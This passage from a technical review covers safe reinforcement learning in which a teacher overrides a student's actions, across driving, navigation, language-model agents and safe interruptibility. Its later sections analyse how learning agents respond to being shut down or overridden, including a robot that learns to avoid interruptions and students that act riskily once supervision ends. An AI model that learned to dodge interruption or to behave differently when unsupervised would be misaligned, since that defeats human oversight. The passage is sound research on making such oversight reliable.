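The teacher has to learn its values from experience. In TS2C, it first drives for 50,000 steps with random noise added to its actions so that it also visits states it would normally avoid. On a real road, noisy driving by an imperfect teacher would itself be dangerous.

If the teacher undervalues a good move, it blocks the student for no reason. If it overvalues a bad one, the student goes ahead. An action that really costs 10 points passes a threshold of 1.2 if the teacher estimates the loss at 1. More generally, if every action value is wrong by at most $\delta$, the estimated loss can be wrong by $2\delta$, and the bound on return weakens to

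$$J(\pi_b) \;\ge\; J(\pi_t) - \frac{\varepsilon + 2\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of half a point per action value adds 100 points to the possible loss.

To reduce this risk, Xue and colleagues train ten value networks with different initial weights on the same data. The teacher uses their average estimate, and also takes over whenever their estimates for the student's actions differ too much, which suggests that the car is in an unfamiliar situation. But because the networks share their training data, their estimates can also all be wrong in the same way. In tests, TS2C performed well only with the ten networks, while the exact threshold for disagreement made little difference, so much of the benefit may come from averaging.

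The teacher in TS2C must also know the task's reward, which Xue and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. It doesn't need a model of the dynamics, but it must be able to work out how likely the student is to take each action.

### Driving with good and bad teachers

Xue and colleagues tested TS2C in the driving simulator MetaDrive, with 100 road scenes for training and 50 others for testing. They saved one driving policy at three stages of its training to obtain teachers of high, medium and low quality. They compared TS2C with EGPO and with Importance Advising, in which the teacher steps in when its values for different actions are far apart. They also compared it with two ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms, SAC and PPO, and with plain imitation.

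In the published learning curves, TS2C students approached their final return within 200,000 steps with all three teachers. EGPO and Importance Advising stayed close to the level of the medium and low teachers and did much worse than TS2C. TS2C also had a lower training cost than both, with one point counted each time the car crashed or left its lane. With the medium teacher, it had a higher return and a lower training cost than SAC and PPO. Imitation had no training cost because the student did not drive during training.

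Students surpassed their teachers in these tests, including teachers trained with SAC or by imitation. When Xue and colleagues put the action-based rule into TS2C and left the rest unchanged, it performed poorly, so the improvement seems to depend on the intervention rule. EGPO did especially badly with the SAC teacher, whose actions varied so little that it overrode the student after almost any deviation. However, EGPO performed best in a simple pendulum task with only one control, where the student only needed to correct the teacher's action slightly, which the action-based rule allowed.

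The safety bound may not explain the low training cost. The algorithm as printed learns its values from the reward alone, and the list of settings contains no weight $\eta$ for cost. The teacher may have prevented crashes only because a crashed car earns less reward.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (*Knowledge Transfer from Simple to Complex*, 2024) later rebuilt TS2C on top of PPO in CARLA, a more realistic simulator. Early in training, its students had about half as many collisions as students without a teacher. After training, they did modestly better than plain PPO. In medium traffic, 87.8 percent of their drives succeeded, compared with 83.8 percent for PPO, and in dense traffic the difference was 0.2 percentage points. The students also drove poorly in early tests without the teacher, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the teacher overriding them too often at the start.

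### Better than the teacher, but better than no teacher?

Zhou and colleagues' own method, S2CD, also overrides actions based on their estimated value, and gradually makes overrides less likely. They tested it with three teachers, two of them from a simpler simulator.

Shenfeld, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *TGRL*, let students surpass their teachers without any overrides. The student receives a bonus for resembling the teacher, while a second policy learns from the task's reward alone. If the student does better than the second policy, the bonus grows, and otherwise it shrinks. The success rates of teachers and students were as follows:

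| Method and task | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| EGPO, driving | 86% | 85% |
| S2CD, highway driving | 91.3% | 94.7% |
| S2CD, highway driving | 80.7% | 91.8% |
| S2CD, highway driving | 66.0% | 74.4% |
| TGRL, crossing a map with lava | 80% | 97% |
| TGRL, crossing a map with lava | 40% | 65% |

Better teachers still produced better students. The S2CD student with the weakest teacher beat that teacher by 8 percentage points, but it reached only 74.4 percent, while PPO reached 83.8 percent without a teacher. PPO trained for 500,000 steps, compared with 300,000 in S2CD's main runs. Even so, surpassing a weak teacher does not show that the teacher was useful. The teacher was clearly useful on the lava map, where SAC alone never succeeded. However, TGRL does not make training safe, because its teacher never stops an action.

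### UOPD: overriding a language-model agent

Researchers also use overrides to train language models for tasks that take many turns, such as finding and buying a product on a shop's website. In *on-policy distillation*, a small student model performs the task and a larger teacher model scores every token the student writes, so that the student learns to write what the teacher would. One bad action can ruin the rest of the attempt, so *UOPD* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lets the teacher replace some of the student's actions before they take effect.

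The uncertainty measure is the teacher's average surprise per token at the student's proposal. For an action $a_t^S$ of $|a_t^S|$ tokens after the history $h_t$, the score and the rule are

$$\delta_t = -\frac{\log \pi_T(a_t^S \mid h_t)}{|a_t^S|}, \qquad \text{override if } \delta_t > \tau_n = \text{Quantile}_{1-r_n}(\mathcal{D}_n).$$

$\mathcal{D}_n$ contains recent scores, and $r_n$ is the share of turns that the teacher should take. With $r_n = 0.3$, the teacher replaces a proposal if it is more surprising to the teacher than 70 percent of recent ones. In the main experiments with the larger student, $r_n$ falls from 0.3 to 0.05. The student learns to imitate the teacher's action on turns where the teacher steps in, and receives the usual token scores on the other turns.

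This rule is also action-based, which makes sense when the aim is to fit a good teacher's skill into a smaller model. Unlike TS2C's rule, it does not depend on whether the unusual action would have worked.

### What the return theorem adds

Zhang and colleagues prove that the override policy $\pi_G$ improves on the unaided student $\pi_S$ under one assumption. Let $\mathcal{I}$ be the set of turns at which the teacher steps in. For each of them, let $\Delta_t$ be the return that the student can expect after the teacher's action, minus the return it could have expected after its own proposal. Then

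$$J(\pi_G) - J(\pi_S) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_G}\Big[\sum_{t \in \mathcal{I}} \Delta_t\Big] \;\ge\; g\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_G}[N_{\text{int}}],$$

where $N_{\text{int}}$ is the number of overrides and $g > 0$ is the least that an override gains on average. With two overrides per task and an average gain of 5 percentage points each, success rises by 10 points. Both returns in $\Delta_t$ assume that the student continues on its own from there, so a brilliant move that the student cannot follow up counts for little.

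The inequality assumes the key point, that overrides help on average. The equation holds for any rule for choosing when the teacher intervenes, even a random one, so it gives no reason to prefer a rule based on uncertainty. It also describes runs in which the teacher helps, not runs by the trained student alone.

Zhang and colleagues tested the assumption on 93 simulated household tasks, with one correction per task and no further training. The student completed 13 tasks alone, 15 with a correction at a random turn and 24 with a correction at an uncertain turn. Timing may explain part of the gain from choosing the turn. The uncertain turn was the first eligible one to cross a threshold, so it probably came earlier than the random one in most runs and left the student more time to benefit.

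Full training provides better evidence, with 88.8 percent success on unfamiliar household tasks when turns were chosen by uncertainty and 83.8 percent when they were chosen at random at the same planned rate. *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (2026) also supports the assumption for other models, because the teacher's takeovers succeeded more often than the untrained student in 11 of 12 combinations of models and tasks.

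### Results, and the missing measure of harm

With a teacher of 7 billion parameters, the success rates after training were:

| Student and task | Untrained student | Distillation without overrides | UOPD | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, household | 15.9% | 85.3% | 88.8% | 92.8% |
| 3 billion parameters, shopping | 1.0% | 66.9% | 69.3% | 77.9% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, household | 3.7% | 84.8% | 86.6% | 92.8% |
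| 1.5 billion parameters, shopping | 2.3% | 52.3% | 58.6% | 77.9% |

UOPD improved on ordinary distillation throughout, but no student reached its teacher's level. On four sets of questions that required several searches, UOPD raised the share of correct answers by 2.7 to 8 percentage points. More overrides did not always help. When the override rate fell only from 50 to 30 percent, the larger student succeeded at shopping 59.4 percent of the time, worse than without any overrides.

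A competing method, FTB, resembles TS2C more closely. According to *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026), it compares how the student continues with and without a correction, and keeps only the corrections that pass this comparison. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, FTB did no better than UOPD and took longer to train. But FTB judges the continuations by the teacher's preferences instead of the actual outcome, so these experiments do not settle whether a reliable estimate of consequences would help.

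An imperfect teacher causes the same problem here as in driving. *DTDD* (2026) found that a related form of takeover helped mostly when the student still performed far worse than its teacher. In a rebuilt version of the shopping task, the teacher was worse than a student trained by ordinary distillation, and its takeovers steered training in the wrong direction.

UOPD does not measure harm separately from performance. Zhang and colleagues report task success, scores, correct answers, the number of turns and the difference between the two models' choices. They also count how often the student returns to an earlier state, a sign of wasted effort. The theorem is about return, so it would cover harm only if the reward included harm.

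The rule is also a poor safeguard because it replaces a fixed share of actions, however dangerous they are. At a rate of 5 percent, the teacher would interrupt about one turn in 20, whether the student's actions were all harmless or all harmful. The teacher would also approve any harmful action that it was likely to take itself. In the simulated shop, a wrong purchase only lowers the score, but with a real account the money would be spent before the student learned from the mistake.

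## A teacher trained before the task is known

A teacher that judges actions by their expected return, as in TS2C, has to know the task's reward, and UOPD needs a teacher that is already good at the task. A designer can't provide either teacher before the task is decided. For instance, a warehouse robot might practise avoiding shelves and people on a test floor months before anyone knows which parcels it will fetch. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023) introduces SaGui (short for "safe guide") for this situation.

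The teacher in SaGui trains in a controlled environment, such as a simulator or a laboratory, where it is free to fail. It observes the cost of each step but no task reward. Later, a student must learn a specific task in the real environment, where the cost per episode must stay within a limit from the beginning. The teacher gives the student a policy to imitate and takes over when the student gets into trouble. As the student becomes safer, the teacher's influence shrinks.

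### Learning to explore without a goal

In many environments the safest policy is to stand still, but a student learns nothing from a teacher that never moves. Yang and colleagues first tried rewarding the teacher only for varied actions. This produced a safe teacher that explored very little, because random movements mostly cancel out. A robot that moves one centimetre in a random direction at each step typically ends up about 30 centimetres from its starting point after 1,000 steps.

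They therefore added a reward for the distance covered in each step. If $x_t$ is the robot's position, $\mathcal{H}$ the entropy of the teacher's policy $\pi_T$ and $d_T$ the cost limit, the teacher solves

$$\max_{\pi_T}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Big(\lVert x_{t+1}-x_t \rVert + \alpha\,\mathcal{H}\big(\pi_T(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\Big)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c_t\right] \le d_T.$$

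The weight $\alpha$ sets how much variety counts relative to distance. The objective does not directly reward visiting new places, so a robot that drove in fast circles would score well. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, but found that combining larger steps with varied actions made the teacher cover much more ground. Students also needed less experience to learn a good policy with this teacher than with the one rewarded only for variety.

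### Pulling the student towards the teacher

The student has its own policy $\pi_S$, because the teacher's policy has no notion of a goal. To make the student safe quickly, SaGui changes its reward for action $a$ to

$$r + \lambda \log \pi_T(a \mid s),$$

along with a bonus for varied actions. The logarithm is a penalty for actions that the teacher would rarely choose. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and a small set of possible actions, the student loses 0.35 points for an action that the teacher would choose half the time, and 2.3 points for one that it would choose once in a hundred times.

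The weight $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier of the student's cost constraint, so the pull towards the teacher depends on how well the student stays within its cost limit and needs no separate schedule. Yang and colleagues compared this weight with a fixed one and one that decreased steadily. Training was equally safe with all three, but the student learned the task fastest with the multiplier.

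Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022) argued in an earlier workshop paper, *Training and Transferring Safe Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, that the pull toward the teacher disappears as the student becomes safe, which leaves the original problem unchanged. This is true if the best policy stays well below the cost limit. But if the student could earn more reward by taking more risk, the best policy incurs as much cost as the limit allows, and the multiplier settles above zero. The student then keeps losing reward for deviating from a teacher that knows nothing about the task.

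### Two ways of fading out the teacher

A reward for imitation takes time to work, so SaGui also lets the teacher choose some of the actions in the real environment. Yang and colleagues tested two rules for deciding when the teacher acts.

Under *linear decay*, the probability that the teacher acts starts at 100 percent and falls by the same amount after each round of training. Early on, control can switch between the teacher and the student at any step, while later the same policy usually keeps control for a whole episode. The probability doesn't depend on danger, so halfway through training the student has control half the time, even if it is heading straight for a hazard.

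Under *control switch*, the student starts every episode. As soon as it incurs a cost, the teacher takes over until the end of the episode. As the student makes fewer mistakes, it keeps control for longer, so the teacher's involvement decreases automatically. This rule also gives the student more experience of its own behaviour early in training.

Under both rules, some of the student's training data come from the teacher, whose behaviour may be very different from the student's. SaGui therefore weights each of the teacher's samples by

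$$\rho = \text{clip}\left(\frac{\pi_S(a \mid s)}{\pi_T(a \mid s)},\; 0.1,\; 2\right).$$

If the teacher brakes with 90 percent probability and the student would brake with 5 percent, the ratio is about 0.06 and the sample receives the minimum weight of 0.1. This makes learning more stable, but the student learns least from the rescues that differ most from its own behaviour. With control switch, SaGui stores the two kinds of experience separately and draws 75 percent of its training samples from the student's own.

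### Tests in three navigation tasks

Yang and colleagues tested SaGui in Safety Gym, where a robot had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards. The teacher trained in the same simulator without the goal. The simplest task had one hazard, and everything stayed in the same place. In the next, a car had to avoid four hazards and four vases, and the goal changed position between episodes. The hardest had eight hazards and a vase, and all the objects moved between episodes. The limits were 5, 8 and 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode, respectively. They trained each method ten times on each task.

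SaGui with control switch kept the average cost within the limit throughout training in all three tasks. EGPO was the only other method to do this, and it had the advantage of a teacher already trained on the real task. After training, EGPO's student was not safe on its own. Only SaGui with control switch produced a safe student with the best performance in every task.

When trained from scratch, CPO and a Lagrangian version of SAC exceeded the limit early in training. They eventually became safe in the two easier tasks but not in the hardest one. Starting from a policy already trained to explore safely did not make their training safe, and it sometimes made the final policy worse. A safe starting policy can quickly become unsafe once training on a new reward begins to change it, and these methods had no separate teacher to take over.

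Linear decay did not keep training safe in the two harder tasks. Further tests in the simplest task showed why SaGui needs both policies. When the teacher chose all the actions, training was safe, but the student did not learn a policy that was both safe and successful. When the student chose all the actions, it eventually performed about as well as with control switch, but it exceeded the limit early in training.

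"Safe" here means that the average cost stayed within the limit, not that the robot avoided every hazard. In the simplest task, training lasted at least 1,250 episodes, so the limit allowed more than 6,000 unsafe steps in total. In the workshop paper, Yang and colleagues claimed only that SaGui prevents violations of the limit "almost completely". The results also exclude the teacher's own training, which is reasonable if the teacher learned in a simulator. That training also serves all the students the teacher later supports.

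### When the two environments differ

Yang and colleagues prove that a teacher that stays within its limit in the controlled environment also stays within the student's limit in the real one, under three conditions:

- Both environments have the same actions.
- The teacher's cost limit is no higher than the student's.
- If two real situations look the same to the teacher, every action has the same expected cost in both, whatever policy the robot follows afterwards.

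The paper's navigation tasks do not strictly meet the last condition. Suppose the robot is in the same position relative to a hazard in two episodes, but the goal is behind the hazard in only one. The teacher doesn't observe the goal, so it can't distinguish the two situations, yet a student that drives straight for the goal will incur a higher cost when the goal is behind the hazard. This does not undermine the theorem, because the proof needs the condition only for policies that ignore the goal, as the teacher's does.

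A physical difference between the environments is more serious. Suppose a robot can stop within 50 centimetres on the test floor, and the teacher has learned to brake 60 centimetres before a hazard. If the warehouse floor is smoother and the robot needs 80 centimetres, it will run into the hazard every time it brakes this way. A stricter cost limit in the controlled environment provides some margin. If the teacher's limit is 3 and the student's is 5, the teacher's cost can be up to two thirds higher in the real environment without exceeding the student's limit. But a small change in stopping distance can increase the cost by much more than that.

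Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the teacher may be of no use if the costs or the typical course of an episode change, and recommend other methods for such cases. Both environments in their experiments had the same physics and hazards, so the experiments did not test this.

The theorem also covers only a teacher that acts alone from the start. With control switch, the teacher takes over in a state the student has reached, perhaps at a speed the teacher would never have reached itself. Even if the teacher does as well from there as it did in training, its costs are added to the student's first one. With a limit of 5, the teacher must therefore average at most 4 after taking over.

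### SRATRL: a threshold that follows the student's record

*Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied similar ideas to changing lanes on a simulated highway. Qisong Yang, the first author of the SaGui paper, helped develop its method, SRATRL (Safety-Regulated Adaptive Transfer Reinforcement Learning). The teacher learned to drive on a simpler highway, where it was rewarded only for distance covered. The student had to move to the rightmost lane, keep up its speed and avoid collisions. At each step, it could move one lane left or right, accelerate, slow down or hold its speed.

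The cost measures how closely the car follows or precedes another vehicle in its current or target lane. If the gap is $g$ metres and the car's speed is $v$ metres per second,

$$c = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{g}{1.2\,v}\right).$$

At 20 metres per second, the cost is zero when the gap is at least 24 metres, 0.25 when it is 18 metres, and 0.75 when it is 6 metres.

SaGui's teacher takes over after any cost, whereas SRATRL's does so only if the cost of the previous step was above a threshold $\tau$. It then drives until the end of the episode. After each round of training, the threshold changes according to the share $\hat r$ of recent steps in which the teacher was driving:

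$$\tau \leftarrow \text{clip}\big(\tau + \kappa\,(r^* - \hat r),\; 0,\; \tau_{\max}\big).$$

Here $r^*$ is a reference rate and $\kappa$, which Huang and colleagues set to 0.5, controls the size of the change. If the reference rate is 5 percent and the student needed the teacher in 25 percent of recent steps, the threshold falls by 0.1. A threshold of 0.3 would drop to 0.2, and at 20 metres per second the teacher would then take over when the gap falls below 19.2 metres instead of 16.8. If the student needed the teacher in only 1 percent of recent steps, the threshold rises by 0.02.

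This rule reinforces itself because a lower threshold makes the teacher take over more often, which raises $\hat r$ and lowers the threshold further. Once the rate is below 5 percent, the threshold keeps rising even if the student stops improving. This is a simple way to fade out the teacher, but if the student starts driving more dangerously when the threshold is already high, the teacher may still take over so rarely that the threshold does not come down. In the experiments, the teacher's share of the driving fell quickly, and cost ended up low with all four reference rates tested, from 0.1 to 10 percent.

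Like SaGui, SRATRL penalises actions that the teacher would rarely choose. It adds the penalty to the target from which the student learns its action values,

$$Q_{\text{target}}(s,a) = r + \lambda \log \pi_T(a \mid s) + \gamma\,V(s'),$$

where $V(s')$ is the estimated value of the next state and $\lambda$ is again the multiplier of the cost constraint. SRATRL also weights the teacher's samples by the ratio of the two policies. But it does not draw a fixed share of samples from the teacher, as SaGui does with control switch. The share depends on how often the teacher has been driving, so old rescues play a smaller part as the student improves.

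### Fewer crashes after training

Each method trained for 500,000 steps. Huang and colleagues then tested the students in light, medium and dense traffic, with 100 drives for each of several random seeds. They also tested them in traffic reconstructed from recordings of a highway in the United States:

| Method | Crashes in light, medium and dense traffic | Average speed (m/s) | Crashes in recorded traffic |
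|---|---|---|---|
| SRATRL | 1%, 1%, 2% | 21.7 | 9% |
| PPO with a Lagrangian constraint | 5%, 5%, 6% | 20.3 | 15% |
| SAC with a Lagrangian constraint | 6%, 8%, 9% | 20.9 | 39% |
| EGPO | 1%, 3%, 4% | 20.9 | 11% |
| Teacher's policy, trained further on the new task | 2%, 3%, 5% | 20.3 | 10% |

Across the three levels of simulated traffic, SRATRL had 75 percent fewer crashes than PPO with a Lagrangian constraint, and its average speed was 6.90 percent higher. These figures come from tests after training, so they describe deployment safety. For training safety, Huang and colleagues provide learning curves in which the crash ratio stays low, but they don't give the total number of crashes.

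The advantage was smaller in the recorded traffic. SRATRL crashed in 9 percent of drives there, 40 percent less often than PPO and only slightly less often than the teacher's policy with further training. The test may have caused some of these crashes, because a recorded car follows its original path and cannot brake for the student. Even so, a student that crashes once in 100 drives in one simulation can be far less safe under slightly different conditions.

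The teacher was useful even though it was not very good at the task. On its own in medium traffic, it crashed in 1 percent of drives, compared with 75 percent for an untrained student, but it averaged only 18.8 metres per second. The trained student crashed just as rarely, drove at 21.8 metres per second and had less than half the teacher's cost.

The student's crash rate depended heavily on how it learned from the teacher. The student crashed in 6 to 9 percent of drives when a fixed rule for taking over replaced the adaptive threshold. When Huang and colleagues also removed the penalty and the weighting of samples, it crashed in 34 to 39 percent, several times as often as students that had no teacher. A student that learns mostly from the teacher's driving may be badly prepared for the situations its own driving leads to.

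### Can the trigger prevent the first failure?

SaGui with control switch and SRATRL both respond after the student has incurred a cost. Whether this is too late depends on what the cost measures.

In SaGui's navigation tasks, the robot incurs a cost only when it enters a hazard or hits a vase. The teacher takes over only after that, so it cannot prevent the first unsafe step of an episode. Since the student starts every episode, this can happen in each one. CISR avoids the problem by placing trigger states around the unsafe set, and SAILR checks each action before it takes effect. SaGui's rule is adequate when a few unsafe steps are acceptable, as in these experiments, but the teacher would take over too late to keep a robot from falling down a staircase.

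In SRATRL, the cost serves as a warning, because the gap usually shrinks before a collision. Suppose the student is driving at 20 metres per second with a threshold of 0.3, so the teacher takes over when the gap falls below 16.8 metres. If the vehicle ahead is travelling at a steady 10 metres per second and the teacher brakes at 8 metres per second squared, the gap shrinks by about 6 metres before the speeds match, and there is no crash. If the vehicle ahead has stopped, the teacher needs 25 metres to stop and hits it. Even a threshold of zero would not prevent this crash, because the cost stays at zero until the gap falls below 24 metres. The formula includes the student's speed but not the other vehicle's, so it treats both situations alike.

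A better warning would include how fast the gap is closing. Huang and colleagues plan to cover more kinds of risk, including vehicles to the side. They also suggest the teacher could return control after a rescue. At present, a student that follows too closely in the first few seconds gets no more practice in that episode.

### A bound on return, not on safety

Huang and colleagues also prove a bound, but only on the return. It limits how far the return of the mixture that drives during training can differ from the teacher's. The bound is the same as the one for the action-based rule in the TS2C paper, except that $\sqrt{-\log \delta}$ replaces the term with the teacher's entropy, where $\delta$ is the lowest probability that the student assigns to any action.

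The new bound is just as loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, it rules out nothing unless the weighted rate of intervention is above about 99.7 percent, and at that rate the student has almost no influence.

The finished student earned 47.3 points per drive and the teacher only 30.4, so staying close to the teacher's return is also not the aim. Huang and colleagues state that their analysis does not guarantee that the student meets the cost constraint, so the evidence for SRATRL's safety is entirely experimental. Because the proof only requires the reward to be bounded, it would also work for cost, but the result would be just as loose.

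### A teacher that only leaves recordings

*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) uses a teacher that never intervenes. The student is a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models. Its weights stay fixed after training, and it adapts to a new task using the record of its own earlier attempts. It learns to do this from recordings of the teacher working out how to do other tasks.

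This teacher sees neither the goal nor the hazards in advance, whereas SaGui's teacher can sense hazards from a distance. It begins by searching, explores more widely when more of its cost budget is left, and avoids places where it has already incurred a cost. In a navigation task, it switches to an expert policy once it has found the goal. In a running task with a hidden speed limit, it switches after incurring its first cost, then runs as fast as the remaining budget allows. The student learns to predict the teacher's next action from the history, the remaining budget and a target return.

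The recordings have to show how to act with different budgets. In a grid world with a hidden goal and obstacles, Kwon and colleagues divided the combinations of remaining budget and future return into 400 cells. The teacher's recordings covered 179 cells when it always started with the same budget and all 400 when its starting budget varied. Students trained on the varied recordings reached the goal more often and had lower costs. In two navigation tasks with a simulated point robot and car, their success rate was nearly twice as high, but costs did not fall consistently.

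Since no teacher is present when the student works on a new task, Kwon and colleagues added a correction called A-Lag. A second output of the network predicts the immediate cost $\hat c$ of each action, and the student's policy $\pi$ becomes

$$\pi_\lambda(a) \;\propto\; \pi(a)\,e^{-\lambda\,\hat c(a)}.$$

If the student would choose an action with a predicted cost of 1 in 60 percent of cases and one with a predicted cost of 0 in the other 40 percent, a multiplier of 2 reduces the first action's share to about 17 percent. The multiplier starts at zero, rises after an episode that exceeds the budget and falls after one that stays below it. It therefore offers no protection in the first episode, and a mistake changes the multiplier only for later episodes. In SaGui, the teacher takes over at the next step.

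Kwon and colleagues tested the student on unfamiliar tasks, with goals and hazards near the edges of the map instead of near the centre, as in training, or with new speed limits. A-Lag lowered the average cost in all five environments, compared with the same kind of student without the correction, but it also lowered the final return in four. With a simulated four-legged runner, the share of episodes over budget fell from 35.6 to 18.4 percent, and the return fell by 18 percent. Those over budget exceeded it by about 12 on average instead of 6, so the average excess across all episodes was about the same. With a two-legged runner, the student went over budget more often with A-Lag, in 15.8 percent of episodes instead of 12.3, but by less each time.

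Kwon and colleagues prove that a higher multiplier never raises the predicted cost of the next action for a given history. They note that the student may still exceed its budget, because its actions also affect what happens later and the network predicts only immediate costs. Although the teacher starts each task without knowing the goal or the hazards, the designer still has to supply a search strategy, an expert policy and a rule for switching between them in advance for each type of environment.

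## How students respond when their actions are overridden

An override changes what a student learns as well as the state it ends up in. SaGui weights its samples to account for this, but many teachers can't control how the student uses its data and don't know its learning algorithm. This may not matter during training, since CISR's second proposition and SAILR's bound on training failures hold for every student. But once the teacher leaves, students trained under the same teacher may differ in whether they avoid a hazard.

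### Interruptions in a warehouse

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes inside a warehouse or 1 point for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and bring it inside, so it earns nothing. Carrying boxes therefore earns only 0.5 points on average. A robot that treats the interruptions as part of the task will stay indoors and sort, even though the person intervened only to keep it dry.

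To prevent this, Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change of the student's policy instead of a feature of the environment. If $\pi$ is the student's own policy and $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ the backup policy, the student acts according to

$$\theta_t\, I(s)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a \mid s) + \big(1-\theta_t\, I(s)\big)\,\pi(a \mid s).$$

Here $I(s)$ is the probability that the situation calls for an interruption, and $\theta_t$ is the probability that the interruption then takes effect. A student is *safely interruptible* if, despite learning with interruptions, its own policy ends up as good as the best policy for a task without them.

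The definition requires $\theta_t$ to approach 1, but if it equals 1 from the start, the student may never learn where the interrupted actions lead. One schedule that works is $\theta = 1 - c/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ counts the student's visits to a state and $c$ is at most 1. With $c = 1$, about 200 of the first 10,000 interruptions in a state would have no effect. A smaller $c$ lowers this number, but it still grows without limit. These failed interruptions are harmless if the robot only gets wet, but dangerous if it is standing at the edge of a cliff.

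Orseau and Armstrong compared two classic algorithms that keep a table of action values. After each step, both move the value of the latest action towards the reward plus the discounted value of what comes next. *Q-learning* estimates that future value from the best action in the next state. *Sarsa* uses the action the student actually takes there, so an interruption affects its estimate when the backup policy chooses that action. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its update instead uses an action drawn from the student's own policy. They left open whether methods that search directly for a good policy can be made safely interruptible. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) later extended safe interruptibility to several agents learning at once.

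### The modified-action model

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, developed a more general model, the *modified-action Markov decision process*. It adds one element to an ordinary MDP, the function

$$P_A(a \mid \pi, s),$$

which gives the probability that action $a$ takes effect in state $s$ when the student's policy is $\pi$. Without a teacher, this is simply $\pi(a \mid s)$. Because the function can depend on the whole policy, the model also covers a teacher that inspects or simulates the student before letting it act. It covers worn-out motors too, since they also turn a chosen action into a different one. In the algorithms that Langlois and Everitt analyse, the student observes which action took effect and learns from that one.

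They distinguish four objectives that a learning algorithm might pursue. The first is the total reward, which the student maximises by comparing whole policies. The other three use action values of the form

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\text{value of } s'\big]$$

and choose the action with the highest $Q$. They differ only in how they calculate the value of the next state:

| Objective | Value of the next state | Algorithm | Response to overrides |
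|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward | Not used | Evolution strategies, genetic algorithms | Adapts to all of them |
| Bellman optimality | $\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ | Q-learning | Ignores them |
| Policy value, chosen action | Average of $Q(s',a')$ over $\pi$ | Virtual Sarsa | Ignores them |
| Policy value, executed action | Average of $Q(s',a')$ over $P_A$ | Empirical Sarsa | Adapts to later ones only |

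In an ordinary MDP, all four objectives lead to an optimal policy. Langlois and Everitt prove one proposition about each objective when a teacher modifies actions. A policy that maximises total reward is the best one for the task with the teacher present (Proposition 1). Bellman optimality and the policy value with chosen actions lead to the best policy for the task without the teacher, because $P_A$ does not appear in their equations (Propositions 2 and 3).

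Proposition 4 states that the policy value with executed actions is the true value of the student and teacher acting together. But the student then picks its current action as if the teacher would let it through, which can make a stable policy impossible. Suppose the teacher overrides an action only when the student chooses it with probability 1. While the probability is lower, the action looks best, so the student increases it. Once the probability reaches 1, the teacher overrides the action and another action looks better.

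How an algorithm responds to overrides can't be predicted from whether it learns about the policy it is following, as Sarsa does, or about another one, as Q-learning does. Earlier researchers had suspected that this was the important difference, but Virtual Sarsa learns about its own policy and still ignores overrides.

The convergence theorems for Q-learning and both kinds of Sarsa require every action to take effect infinitely often in every state. A teacher that reliably blocks a dangerous action violates this condition, however much the student explores.

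### A short route past a hazard

In a small example, a student earns 10 points for reaching a goal and nothing for other moves, with a discount factor of 0.9. The short route takes one move to a ledge and one long stride from there to the goal. The student falls on 20 percent of strides, which ends the episode without reward. The long route takes five safe moves. Whenever the student proposes the stride, the teacher makes it step back to the start instead.

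Without the teacher, the stride is worth $0.8 \times 10 = 8$ points, so the routes are worth

$$\text{short: } 0.9 \times 8 = 7.20, \qquad \text{long: } 0.9^4 \times 10 = 6.56.$$

While the teacher is present, a student that always heads for the ledge never reaches the goal and gets no reward, so a student that maximises reward learns to take the long route. If it has stopped learning by the time the teacher leaves, it keeps taking that route. If it is still learning and tries the stride, it will discover that the short route now gives more reward.

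The theory predicts that a Q-learning student will take the short route. If the teacher occasionally allows a stride, as Orseau and Armstrong require, the student learns that the stride is worth 8 points. It then keeps returning to the ledge, and the teacher nearly always sends it back. Once the teacher is gone, the student takes that route and falls in one episode out of five.

If the teacher never lets a stride through, the theorem no longer applies, and the stride keeps the initial value that the designer's program gave it. If this was zero, the student considers only the step back from the ledge. Going to the ledge, stepping back and then taking the long route is worth $0.9^2 \times 6.56 = 5.31$ points, less than the 6.56 points for taking the long route from the start, so the student does the latter. If the initial value was 10, a common kind of setting for encouraging exploration, the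 student values the short route at 9 points and keeps going to the ledge.

| Student | Estimated value of short route | With the teacher | After the teacher has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximiser | 0 if it always goes there | Long route | Long route |
| Q-learning, some strides let through | 7.20 | Returns to the ledge | Short route, 20% falls |
| Q-learning, none let through, initial value 0 | 5.31 | Long route | Long route |
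| Q-learning, none let through, initial value 10 | 9.00 | Returns to the ledge | Short route, 20% falls |

A setting unrelated to safety can thus determine whether the student falls. In the last case, experience after the teacher leaves does not correct the behaviour either. The student learns that the stride is worth 8 points instead of 10, but the short route is still worth more than the long one. Q-learning solves the original task, whose reward makes the risk worthwhile.

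The reward maximiser's apparent safety here depends on what the teacher does. Suppose the teacher replaces the stride with a careful step that leads safely to the goal in two moves. The short route is now worth 8.1 points under supervision, so the reward maximiser takes it. On the ledge, proposing the stride earns the student as much as proposing the careful step, because the careful step takes effect either way. When the teacher leaves, a student that still proposes the stride falls one time in five. Q-learning instead learns the careful step's true value of 9 points. It takes that step on its own, unless the stride's untested initial value was higher.

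### Four algorithms in small worlds

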